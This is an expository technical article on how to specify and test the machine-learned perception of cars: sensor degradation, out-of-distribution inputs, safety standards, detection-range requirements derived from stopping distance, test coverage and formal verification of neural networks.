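# Testing machine-learned vehicle perception against unfamiliar inputs, degraded sensors and delay

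## How vehicle perception can fail when its software has no fault

The perception system of a car or truck consists of the sensors and software that turn raw measurements into a list of the objects, lanes and free space around the vehicle. Automatic emergency braking, lane keeping and driverless taxis all depend on such a system. Its main component is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal values engineers fit to labelled example images. These values take the place of a hand-written rule for what a pedestrian looks like, and a reviewer cannot read them line by line like ordinary code.

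A vehicle that relies on machine-learned perception can miss a person in the road even when its software runs as written. The scene may contain something unlike the training images, a dirty or dazzled sensor may deliver too little signal, or a correct detection may reach the brakes too late. The US road-safety regulator has investigated Tesla's driver-assistance software over crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

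### One frame, from exposure to braking

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, divides the work of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A single camera frame triggers all four. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres a second) when a pedestrian steps out ahead.

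Light from the pedestrian passes through the windscreen and the lens. It then reaches the image sensor through a Bayer filter, a mosaic of red, green and blue patches that leaves each pixel with one colour. An image signal processor fills in the missing colours and balances the bright and dark parts of the picture. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, trace camera problems to damaged lenses, dead pixels and errors in this processor, as well as to glare and weather. Many of these problems produce a frame that has its normal size and place in the sequence but shows little or nothing of the pedestrian, so a check that only counts frames would miss them.

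The network takes the frame as an array of numbers and returns a set of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. A typical detector has a fixed list of labels, so for an object outside the list it can return only a wrong label or no box at all. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes both outcomes. A missing box is usually worse for braking, because the later stages then receive data showing free road where the object stands. The confidence score is a poor safeguard, because networks tend to produce confident wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) explains that this happens because networks extend the patterns they have learned to data where those patterns may not hold.

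A tracker then links boxes from successive frames, which gives each object a speed and discards detections that appear in only one frame. A planner predicts where the pedestrian will be and chooses to brake, and a controller builds brake pressure. If the tracker waits for three consecutive detections from a camera running at 30 frames a second, the wait after the first detection is 67 milliseconds, and the car travels 1.9 metres in that time. Each further tenth of a second of delay, at any stage, adds 2.8 metres. End-to-end latency is the total time from the sensor's exposure to the moment the brakes or steering act on what it recorded. The road can change during that time, so the car may respond to outdated information even if every stage computed its result correctly.

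Poor timing can also cause errors when a vehicle combines several sensors. Possenti and colleagues list poor synchronisation as a source of sensor problems. If software treats a camera frame and a laser scan taken 100 milliseconds apart as simultaneous, a cyclist crossing at 5 metres a second appears in two places, half a metre apart.

### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. It is the only common sensor that can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. A single image doesn't measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it from geometry. Because a camera depends on light from other sources, it works less well in darkness, in low sun and during the sudden change in brightness at a tunnel exit. Rain, fog and drops on the glass also degrade the image.

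Lidar supplies its own light, so it works by night as well as by day. It usually emits laser pulses and times their echoes, which return from an object 30 metres away after about 200 nanoseconds. Some units measure a shift in the light's frequency instead. The output is a cloud of points with accurate three-dimensional positions. Fog and rain scatter and weaken the pulses, and absorbent surfaces send little back. Possenti and colleagues describe how the unit also ages as its emitters lose power, its scanning parts wear and heat degrades its components.

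Radar transmits radio waves a few millimetres long, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and estimates the range, speed and angle of whatever reflects them. It works in darkness and copes well with bad weather, but it gives a much coarser picture. Its typical errors often come from extra signals. Waves that bounce off a barrier on the way back can produce a "ghost" vehicle where none exists, and other radars can interfere. Water or dust on the radar's cover weakens the signal. Misalignment is harder to notice. A radar turned by two degrees places an object 100 metres ahead about 3.5 metres to one side, which is roughly the width of a lane.

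Fog degrades the camera and the lidar at the same time, so a vehicle with both has less redundancy in fog than you would expect from the number of sensors.

### Unfamiliar in what sense

Engineers limit their claims about a driving system to its operational design domain (ODD), the road, speed, weather and light conditions for which they design it. A simple ODD might be "motorways, in daylight, without snow, up to 130 km/h". The concept began in the car industry, and European aviation regulators have adapted it for machine learning, but it is less precise than it sounds. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that some engineers define the domain by the vehicle and its surroundings, such as position and weather, while others define it by properties of the image, such as brightness and contrast. If the light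 conditions are specified only as "daylight", engineers still don't know how dark an image taken under a wet railway bridge may be.

The training examples are a sample from some joint probability distribution *p(x, y)*, where *x* is an input such as an image and *y* is its correct label. An input is in-distribution if it could plausibly have come from that distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Nobody can write down the distribution of all daytime motorway pictures, so any practical test is an estimate. OOD detectors return a score for how unlike the training data an input is.

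One type of distribution shift is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes while *p(y|x)*, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Dark frames, which were rare in training, become the norm, but what counts as a pedestrian does not change. The network can still do badly because training reduces its average error on the daytime images and hardly constrains its output on other inputs.

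Night driving fits this definition well, and more night images in training can help because the camera usually still records the pedestrian. A muddy lens is a different problem. The same brown frame could come from an empty road or from one with a child standing on it, and training can't recover what the sensor never recorded. The difference matters to testers because a muddy lens calls for cleaning, another sensor or a slower car rather than more data.

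Semantic shift changes the meaning of the content. Li and colleagues give the example of a kangaroo appearing when the driving training set holds cars and pedestrians from city streets. The kangaroo class had a *p(y)* of zero in training and now has a probability above zero. The York paper calls a change in *p(y)* label shift and treats it as one kind of semantic shift. It also describes concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but *p(y|x)* changes. This would happen if a country gave an existing road marking a new legal meaning.

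Researchers do not fully agree on where covariate shift ends and semantic shift begins. Li and colleagues group familiar objects with unseen characteristics, such as a vehicle with a large bullbar, under covariate shift. Dario and colleagues count new attributes of known classes as semantic shift. The first reading is more useful for road vehicles, because a car with a bullbar is still a car and calls for the same braking.

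### The world, the design domain and what the network learned

Hodge and colleagues relate these ideas in a diagram of nested regions. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could encounter in the world. C, inside W, is the design domain, for which the developer must argue that the vehicle is safe. M, inside C, is the part of the design domain that the trained model covers. M contains holes, labelled B, where the model gives wrong answers. For a vehicle meant to drive anywhere in any conditions, C equals W.

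Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside C, and the developer never promised to handle it. A rare European sign lies inside C but may fall outside M, because too few training images show it for the model to learn it. Another sign may fall into B because the developer tuned the training settings for the best overall score, and the model that scored best happens not to have learned that sign. These failures look the same to the driver but need different remedies. The first calls for keeping the car out of China or enlarging C, the second for collecting more pictures, and the third for changing the training.

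An input can satisfy every stated condition of use and still be out-of-distribution. For example, a kangaroo on a dry country road at noon is within a design domain defined as "rural roads, dry, daylight". A monitor that checks only the weather, the map and the time would not flag it.

Training data can also include conditions outside those for which a network is intended. Dario and colleagues studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and wrote a design domain that includes a cone of permitted approach positions and angles. When they checked the 12,212 synthetic training images of a public dataset against the cone, only 7,868, about 64%, lay inside. They removed the rest before training. The case comes from aviation and from one dataset, but a car developer who buys or reuses recordings has the same reason to check them.

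Neither boundary determines whether the network's answer is right. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument and proposes checking whether an input is outside the "model scope", the set of inputs on which a particular model is correct. A network may generalise and draw a correct box around a type of lorry absent from its training data. It may also miss an ordinary pedestrian in daylight, which researchers call an in-distribution error. The paper's experiments on popular image datasets showed that very good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety.

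Terminology differs between papers. The York review counts the holes B as out-of-distribution with respect to the model, while Dario and colleagues would class many of the same failures as in-distribution errors, because the training data did contain such inputs. The second usage is safer for judging a monitor, because a detector that only compares an input with the training data cannot be expected to react in B, where the input looks familiar but the model's answer is wrong.

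A wrong answer, in turn, need not endanger anyone. If the network labels the kangaroo "pedestrian", the label is false and the car brakes.

### Broken, or working and not good enough

Safety engineers also distinguish problems by cause. In the standard vocabulary that Possenti and colleagues quote, a fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. It may appear as an error, which is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. The error may lead to a failure, in which the component stops behaving as intended. A cracked solder joint in a camera is a fault, the false pixel values it causes are errors, and the loss of the picture is a failure. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the ISO 26262 series, is meant to keep the risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems at a reasonable level.

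A functional insufficiency is a limitation that makes a system inadequate for a situation even though everything works as built. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, is for keeping risk reasonable when hazards come from such insufficiencies, either in the specification or in the performance of the parts. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. Low sun can be one if its glare washes out a camera's image. ISO's draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) gives a system unable to handle uncommon road signs as an example of a gap in the specification.

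ISO 21448 separates inadequate specifications from design faults because the two need different measures, though ISO concedes in the introduction that an inadequate specification could also be considered a design fault. Engineers working under ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it. With a trained network, that assumption is in doubt, and there may be no departure to find because the network may perform every multiplication correctly.

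ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts the other two standards to the parts of a vehicle that use AI. ISO already lists it, like ISO 21448, as due for revision.

In practice, faults and insufficiencies can combine. Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software trouble to ISO 26262 and weather to ISO 21448, yet they call all of it a "fault", as much of the perception literature does. A broken windscreen heater that lets frost cover the camera falls under both standards. Delay can also be of either kind. A crashed process that drops frames is a fault, whereas a network that was always too slow for motorway speed is an insufficiency. This distinction does not match the earlier one between kinds of shift, because covariate shift can come from either. Among its causes, Hodge and colleagues list a worn sensor mounting that vibrates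 and software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit, but also heavier fog than the designers expected and an American car imported to Britain.

A developer who looks only for faults can overlook a dangerous component. As *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises, ISO 26262 rates hazardous events by their severity, how often the vehicle is exposed to the situation and how well people can control the outcome. Each event then receives an integrity level from A to D, or the mark QM if ordinary quality management is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a perception module marked QM that fails to identify road objects under specific conditions. This failure is hazardous even though no hardware has failed, and the QM mark does not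 show how often those conditions occur.

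## Setting requirements for conditions, detection range and response time

A tester cannot check a requirement such as "the car shall detect pedestrians", because it does not specify which pedestrians, at what distance, in what light or how reliably. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) uses a four-part definition of testing: a statement about the system, a metric, a set of conditions and a reference that supplies the right answer. The review also found that the safety standards of the time, including the forerunner of ISO 21448, left the details of perception tests to manufacturers. Developers must therefore work out the numbers themselves, and they usually start from a hazard.

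### From a hazard to a number

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents the full process of setting requirements for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. Its developers identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which is very severe, though the driver can still brake. It might also brake for a "ghost" pedestrian, in which case the driver can do almost nothing. One top-level requirement covers both hazards: SMIRK shall brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

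The developers then split this requirement in two. Whenever the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, the network must recognise a pedestrian, and it must reject objects unlike its training data. They then allowed the network to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m and to produce false detections at a rate of at most 0.1% per image within 80 m. In 99% of five-image sequences taken at 10 frames a second, it may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

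The developers took a further target, 93% accuracy within 80 m, from a worked example in published guidance rather than from the hazards, and then checked it in simulation. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. On the final verification data, the complete system had a rate of 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit.

### Giving each triggering condition a scale

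According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), engineers following ISO 21448 specify the system and then search systematically for its insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the next step, combining a triggering condition with a driving situation to create a test scenario. For example, a scenario might combine low sun with a pedestrian crossing at a junction.

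"Fog" and "dirt" are still too vague to test. Requirements need to specify fog by visibility in metres, darkness by illuminance in lux at the pedestrian, and dirt by the share of the lens it covers. A developer of a town car might require full performance in light down to 10 lux (roughly a lit street at night), in visibility down to 60 m, and with up to 20% of the lens covered. These limits are illustrative, but specific enough for a tester to reproduce.

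A single limit for every situation can be stricter than necessary. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested a driving planner under sensor noise and found that one overall noise limit was too strict for four of six scenarios. It proposes a separate limit for each scenario.

### A worked example: stopping from 50 km/h

A car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The distance it needs to stop is

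*d = v·t + v²/(2a)*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the response time and *a* the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act and the second is the braking distance. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s² on a dry road, the car needs 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 m. At 4 m/s² on a wet road it needs 6.9 + 24.1 = 31 m.

The response time here is the end-to-end latency of the frame that triggers braking, so the camera must capture that frame at least 31 m away on a wet road. Detection has to begin earlier because the tracker needs more than one frame. To avoid false alarms, *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of pedestrian safety, requires three consecutive detections before emergency braking, so one frame without a detection restarts the count.

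Suppose the camera delivers 10 frames a second and the developer wants the car to tolerate one miss at the worst moment, after two detections. The sequence is then two detections, a miss and three more detections, or six frames. These take up to 0.6 s, during which the car travels 8.3 m. The required detection range becomes 39.4 m (rounded up to 40 m) on a wet road and 32 m on a dry one.

A faster camera allows the network to miss more frames. At 30 frames a second, the same 0.6 s contains 18 frames, and three consecutive detections are guaranteed if the network misses no more than five. The developer can instead keep the six-frame rule, which now takes 0.2 s, and reduce the required detection range on wet roads to 34 m.

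The full requirement for the slower camera could read as follows:

> At speeds up to 50 km/h on a wet road, the perception system shall detect a pedestrian standing in the car's lane from a distance of 40 m. It shall run at 10 frames a second or more and miss the pedestrian in at most one of any six consecutive frames. These requirements apply when there is at least 10 lux at the pedestrian, visibility is at least 60 m and no more than 20% of the lens is covered.

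SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians would be too loose for this car. If misses were independent, about 2.7% of approaches would not produce three consecutive detections in the six available frames. Real misses tend to cluster, since a parked van that hides the pedestrian in one frame usually hides them in the next. The requirement therefore limits misses within a short window as well as overall.

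Keeping track of an object needs a separate limit. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers the case of a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses the car it has already found after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

A requirement for false detections also needs a time scale. A network that runs continuously at 10 frames a second processes 36,000 images an hour, so a false detection rate of 0.1% per image would mean 36 false detections an hour. SMIRK runs its network only after a radar alarm, so the same rate would produce far fewer per hour.

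### How far the answer depends on road, speed and response

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) require a stop sign to be recognised before the car comes within stopping distance of it. Five networks process the same images, and the sign counts as recognised when their average confidence exceeds a threshold. Fog and low sun affected the results most.

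Their version of the formula includes a friction coefficient, for which they quote 0.7 to 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 on wet or icy asphalt. With their wet-road value of 0.25, the car in the example needs 47 m to stop instead of 31 m. They also cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 s for automated vehicles in California. A response time of 0.9 s instead of 0.5 s adds another 5.6 m. A required detection range is therefore hard to interpret unless the requirement also states the deceleration and response time used to calculate it.

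Rain can lengthen the stopping distance and shorten the detection range at once. If the system can detect a pedestrian from only 20 m away on the wet road, the same calculation gives a maximum speed of about 32 km/h. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) similarly requires automated lane keeping systems, which it covers on roads closed to pedestrians, to adapt their maximum speed to their actual detection range and braking ability.

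The regulation sets a minimum forward range of 46 m for speeds up to 60 km/h, rising to 150 m at 130 km/h, assuming braking at 5 m/s². Subtracting the braking distance leaves enough range for 1.1 s of travel at 60 km/h but only about 0.5 s at 130 km/h. A system that takes 0.8 s to respond could therefore meet the minimum range at 130 km/h and still be unable to stop within it. The regulation's definition of detection range also accounts for sensor wear over the vehicle's life, so a measurement with new sensors is not enough to show that a system meets the minimum.

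Perception requirements cannot prevent every collision. In 2 of SMIRK's 25 simulated pedestrian tests, the system recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity, but the car still hit them. In one test, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 16 m/s, which would have needed 29 m to stop with the dry-road values above. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s, which would have needed almost 16 m.

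### When the combinations are too many

Four conditions with three levels each give 81 combinations. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) list 21 driving behaviours, such as changing lanes or emergency braking, and cross them with operating conditions to produce scenarios. If all 21 behaviours applied to each of the 81 combinations, there would be 1,701 scenarios.

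Pairwise testing reduces such a set by requiring only that every pair of levels occur together at least once. Nine tests are enough for the 81 combinations:

| Test | Light at pedestrian | Visibility | Lens covered | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 lux | 500 m | 0% | adult |
| 2 | 10,000 lux | 150 m | 10% | child |
| 3 | 10,000 lux | 60 m | 20% | half-hidden adult |
| 4 | 100 lux | 500 m | 10% | half-hidden adult |
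| 5 | 100 lux | 150 m | 20% | adult |
| 6 | 100 lux | 60 m | 0% | child |
| 7 | 10 lux | 500 m | 20% | child |
| 8 | 10 lux | 150 m | 0% | half-hidden adult |
| 9 | 10 lux | 60 m | 10% | adult |

Running only nine tests assumes that combining two conditions at a time is enough to expose a failure. The tests cover only a third of the possible three-way combinations, and none of them combines the darkest street, the thickest fog and the dirtiest lens. A tester who is concerned about that combination has to add it manually.

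SMIRK's developers used a pairwise tool to cut 2,430 combinations to 25 tests. These tests cannot cover every pair in the full list, although the developers reported complete pairwise coverage. Six pedestrian appearances and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each test contains only one of them. Only one test has a pedestrian walking straight towards the car, and that pedestrian is not the child. Pairwise tools can leave out impossible pairs, but a child walking towards a car is possible.

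In situation coverage, a broader idea, engineers divide the operating conditions into a grid of distinct situations and count how many their tests or requirements cover. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) apply this to camera degradation in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. They start from an existing list of thirty factors, leave out those that only slow or drop frames, and give each remaining factor a few states, such as no, low or high obstruction of the lens. They then combine the states within five groups and remove contradictory combinations, which leaves grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations. Each situation supplies the conditions for a requirement of the form "at 50 m, identify pedestrians on or near the crossing under these conditions".

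The work is a position paper that runs no detector and contains no measurements. The expert consultation that would choose the factors is only assumed. The grids also omit combinations across groups. Obstruction of the lens belongs to "usage" and low light to "environment", so no grid contains a dirty lens at night. Crossing all five grids would give about 80 million situations. The states are also a problem, because a "low" scratch is one that the AI tolerates and a "high" scratch is one that impairs detection. The same scratch could therefore change category with the network under test. Defining the states by the measured share of the lens area that is scratched would avoid this.

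Every cell also needs enough data. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show that meeting a target in one condition counts as evidence for another only after a test in that other condition. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% takes at least 299 independent recordings, all without an error (about 3 divided by the limit). That makes 2,691 recordings for the nine tests and 24,219 for all 81 combinations. Frames from one drive do not count separately, because they show the same road and weather. The validation set of nuScenes, a widely used public driving dataset, has 24 daylight scenes labelled as rain.

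### Sampling by frequency or by danger

A random sample of ordinary driving contains each condition about as often as it occurs, so it gives a fair estimate of average performance but includes very few frames of a rare danger. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) instead ranks frames by risk, giving each type of dangerous condition a weight that rises with severity, exposure, difficulty of detection and the risk of overreliance. Hüger used each method to select 200 frames from a pool of 1,000. A missed pedestrian in a risk-relevant condition appeared in 34.0% of the random frames and in 98.5% of those with the highest risk scores.

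Most of that difference comes from how Hüger counts critical failures. A frame counts only if it belongs to one of the risk categories, and 634 of the 1,000 frames belong to none, so a random sample should score about 37% at most. The small detector in the study also missed 95.5% of pedestrians in the random set, so almost any frame with pedestrians would have shown a failure.

The method also cannot supply conditions absent from the pool. The risk-ranked set included both of the pool's night frames but none of its three frames with glare. Hüger had given glare and blur lower weights partly because they were rare in the data, which is a poor reason if the aim is to find neglected dangers. A developer needs both kinds of sample, since the risk-ranked one helps find failures but can't be used to estimate how often they occur on the road.

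### What an average conceals

SMIRK's network found 99.9% of the pedestrians in its internal test images and easily met the 7% limit on misses. It found only 78% in the 778 images with partly hidden pedestrians. Those images made up 0.6% of the set but accounted for 169 of the 191 misses. A developer who looked only at the overall figure could release the system without noticing its weakness in detecting pedestrians who step out from behind something.

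Mean average precision (mAP), the usual accuracy score for object detection, has the same weakness. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a vehicle 10 m ahead on a collision course. They calculate how hard the car would have to brake because of each missed object. On two public datasets, 65% to 93% of all perception errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

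For a stationary object, solving the stopping-distance formula for deceleration gives *a = v²/(2(R − v·t))*, where *R* is the distance to the object. If the car in the example first responds to a frame taken 20 m from the pedestrian, it has to brake at 7.4 m/s², which is more than the 6 m/s² assumed for a dry road. From 30 m it needs 4.2 m/s², which is well within the limit for a dry road but slightly above the limit for a wet one. The same missed detection can be harmless or fatal depending on distance and road surface, so a requirement has to state both.

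A useless detector can also meet a limit on only one type of error. Patel and Jung studied a lidar system that discards uncertain detections to keep the share of wrong ones below a limit. When they applied its settings to a new condition and the 1% limit still held, the system kept at most 29% of its correct detections. A system that reported nothing would also meet such a limit, so a requirement on false detections needs to be paired with one on missed objects.

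## What software verification covers and what it leaves open

Once a requirement contains numbers, the developer has to show that the software meets it. ISO 26262 describes how to do this for ordinary vehicle code. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* that the standard limits failure rates for hardware but prescribes methods for software according to the integrity level. These methods work well on the code around a neural network but reveal little about whether the network recognises a pedestrian.

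### What the ISO 26262 methods catch

In a requirements-based test, the tester gives the software an input whose correct output is known. Suppose a radar's driver software reports speed in km/h, but the tracker treats the number as metres per second. A car approaching at 36 km/h (10 m/s) then appears to approach at 36 m/s, and one test with a target of known speed exposes the mistake.

Static analysis examines code without running it. It can find, for example, that the function collecting the network's bounding boxes reserves memory for only 100 and never checks the count. Tests on quiet streets would pass, but at a crowded crossing the 101st box would overwrite other data.

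Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests execute. Statement coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. For level D, ISO 26262 highly recommends a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition can change a decision by itself. If the car brakes when "confidence is above 0.5 and distance is below 30 m", this takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. Coverage shows which code the tests never reached, but it doesn't find errors directly. The unreached code is often the code that handles a missing camera frame, because ordinary recordings rarely contain one.

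A stale buffer is memory that still holds an old frame. If the camera stops and the software keeps reading that memory, the network still returns good detections, but of road the car has already passed. Testers can expose this through fault injection, by deliberately stopping the camera and checking that the software rejects frames with an old timestamp. Timing and resource tests catch results that are late because the network is too slow. A network that needs 40 ms per frame cannot keep up with a camera running at 30 frames a second. If the software queues the frames, its results are 0.2 s late after one second of driving and 12 s late after a minute.

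The network in the vehicle also differs from the one the developers trained. Engineers convert the trained network to the chip's format, store its weights with fewer digits (quantization) and simplify its structure. ISO 26262 includes back-to-back testing, which compares the outputs of both versions on the same inputs. Scholz and colleagues did this for a network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor. They allowed a total conversion error of one degree, or about 0.017 in the sine and cosine values that the network outputs. More than 95% of the differences were within 0.005. They also limited the mean squared error to 0.005, which is much looser because it corresponds to a typical error of about four degrees. The measured mean squared error was 0.0000029. They assumed that the final step, code generation, worked correctly.

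An average error is less useful for a pedestrian detector. If the confidence threshold is 0.5, a pedestrian scored at 0.51 before compression and 0.49 afterwards disappears from the output. A back-to-back test of a detector should therefore compare the objects that each version detects and count those that only one version finds.

A hazardous network can be exempt from the stricter methods if it is rated only QM. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* gives this rating to the mistaken activation of a hands-off driving feature, on the grounds that the driver remains responsible.

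### Testing behaviour that lies in the weights

The code that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply inputs by weights, add the products and replace negative results with zero. It performs the same steps on every image, so processing one photograph of an empty car park can execute every line. If an engineer replaced all the weights with random numbers, line coverage would still be 100%, although the network would no longer recognise anything.

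DeepXplore, a 2017 testing tool, introduced neuron coverage as an attempt at a more useful measure. It is the share of neurons (the network's individual computing units) whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. A neuron that stays inactive throughout the tests may respond to something missing from them, such as snow.

High neuron coverage is easy to reach. In a layer of 20 neurons, one image that activates ten of them and another that activates the other ten give full coverage. Yet those two images produce only two of the layer's more than a million possible on/off patterns. An active neuron also doesn't show that the network's answer was right. Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that generating images to raise neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural images.

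Supporters of the approach have responded with finer criteria, which divide each neuron's output range into sections or count combinations of neurons. These criteria are harder to satisfy, but nobody knows what level of coverage would be enough for a car. A more modest use, which is easier to defend, is to look for images that produce neuron outputs outside the range seen in training and check whether the network handles them correctly.

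Metamorphic testing addresses the shortage of labelled images. The tester alters an input in a way that should change the output predictably, then compares the outputs before and after. If the tester mirrors a street scene, for example, each pedestrian box should move to the mirrored position. A box that disappears reveals an error without the need for a label. DeepTest, a tool from 2018, tested steering networks this way. It added effects such as rain, fog and blur to images and checked that the steering angle stayed nearly the same.

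A network that misses the pedestrian in both the original and the altered image still passes the test. Testers can reduce this problem by also using a labelled set. The assumed relation may also be false; for example, mirroring a "keep left" sign changes its meaning. Testers can avoid this by applying each relation only to outputs for which it holds, such as pedestrian boxes in the case of mirroring. Neither measure helps if the altered image doesn't resemble anything a camera could record, so someone has to check the images for realism, as they would with the corrupted recordings used in other robustness tests.

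### Proving a property for every nearby image

All of these methods try a finite number of inputs, whereas formal verification proves a statement about every input in a set. The most common statement is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image *x* if it gives the same answer for every input within distance ε of *x*. Distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel value, so every pixel may vary independently by up to ε.

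The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If the original inputs are x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, and each can vary by up to ε = 0.1, then x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6]. The smallest possible value of 2x₁ − x₂ is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, and the largest is 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. Both are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the output lies in [1.2, 1.8].

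This range is exact, but ranges tend to become too wide as neurons are combined. Suppose the neuron above gives the score for "pedestrian" and another neuron, ReLU(x₁ + 0.2), gives the score for "background", which lies in [1.1, 1.3]. "Pedestrian" always wins, because both scores depend on the same x₁ and its score is higher by x₁ − x₂ − 0.2, which is always at least 0.1. The two ranges can't show this because they overlap. More advanced tools keep track of such connections by bounding each neuron with linear expressions. They also split the problem into smaller cases. Here, dividing the range of x₁ into four equal parts is enough to prove with simple ranges that "pedestrian" always wins.

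Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and has to prove the property or find a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks. A year later there were eleven teams and 30 benchmarks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, although 1,080 of those problems involve text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Its results on four image benchmarks were as follows:

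| Network | Size | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Label survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced YOLOv2 object detector | 52 × 52 pixel images | At least one box still identifies the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Label survives small changes to every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |
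| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | Label survives a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |

The VGG16 result shows that a large number of parameters no longer rules out a proof, although *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes network verification as feasible only for networks of modest size. These verification problems are still much easier than those in a car. A 1920 × 1080 camera image has 767 times as many pixels as the detector's input, and the detector property allows any number of false boxes as long as one correct box remains.

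The traffic-sign networks did badly even though two of the three classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly. In the indoor benchmark, the camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees, far too little to represent a loose mounting.

Proofs remain difficult even for networks trained to make them easier. One of the competition's small image classifiers, trained for robustness to pixel changes of up to 3% of the brightness range, labelled 57% of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove robustness for only 35%.

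Verification tools also contain errors. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. A developer who relies on a proof therefore needs evidence that the tool is correct, or at least the same result from a second tool.

### From pixel bounds to fog, blur and camera movement

Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pedestrian's coat has a value of 0.2 and the road behind it 0.5. Fog might move both halfway towards a pale grey of 0.9, giving 0.55 for the coat and 0.70 for the road. The pedestrian is still visible, but the coat has changed by 0.35, so a pixel-wise bound needs an ε of at least 0.35 to include this image. An ε of only 0.15 already allows an image in which coat and road are both 0.35 and the pedestrian has vanished. No network could find the pedestrian in that image, so a failed proof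 wouldn't show whether the network can handle fog. A splash of dirt doesn't fit a small pixel-wise bound either, because it changes a few pixels completely.

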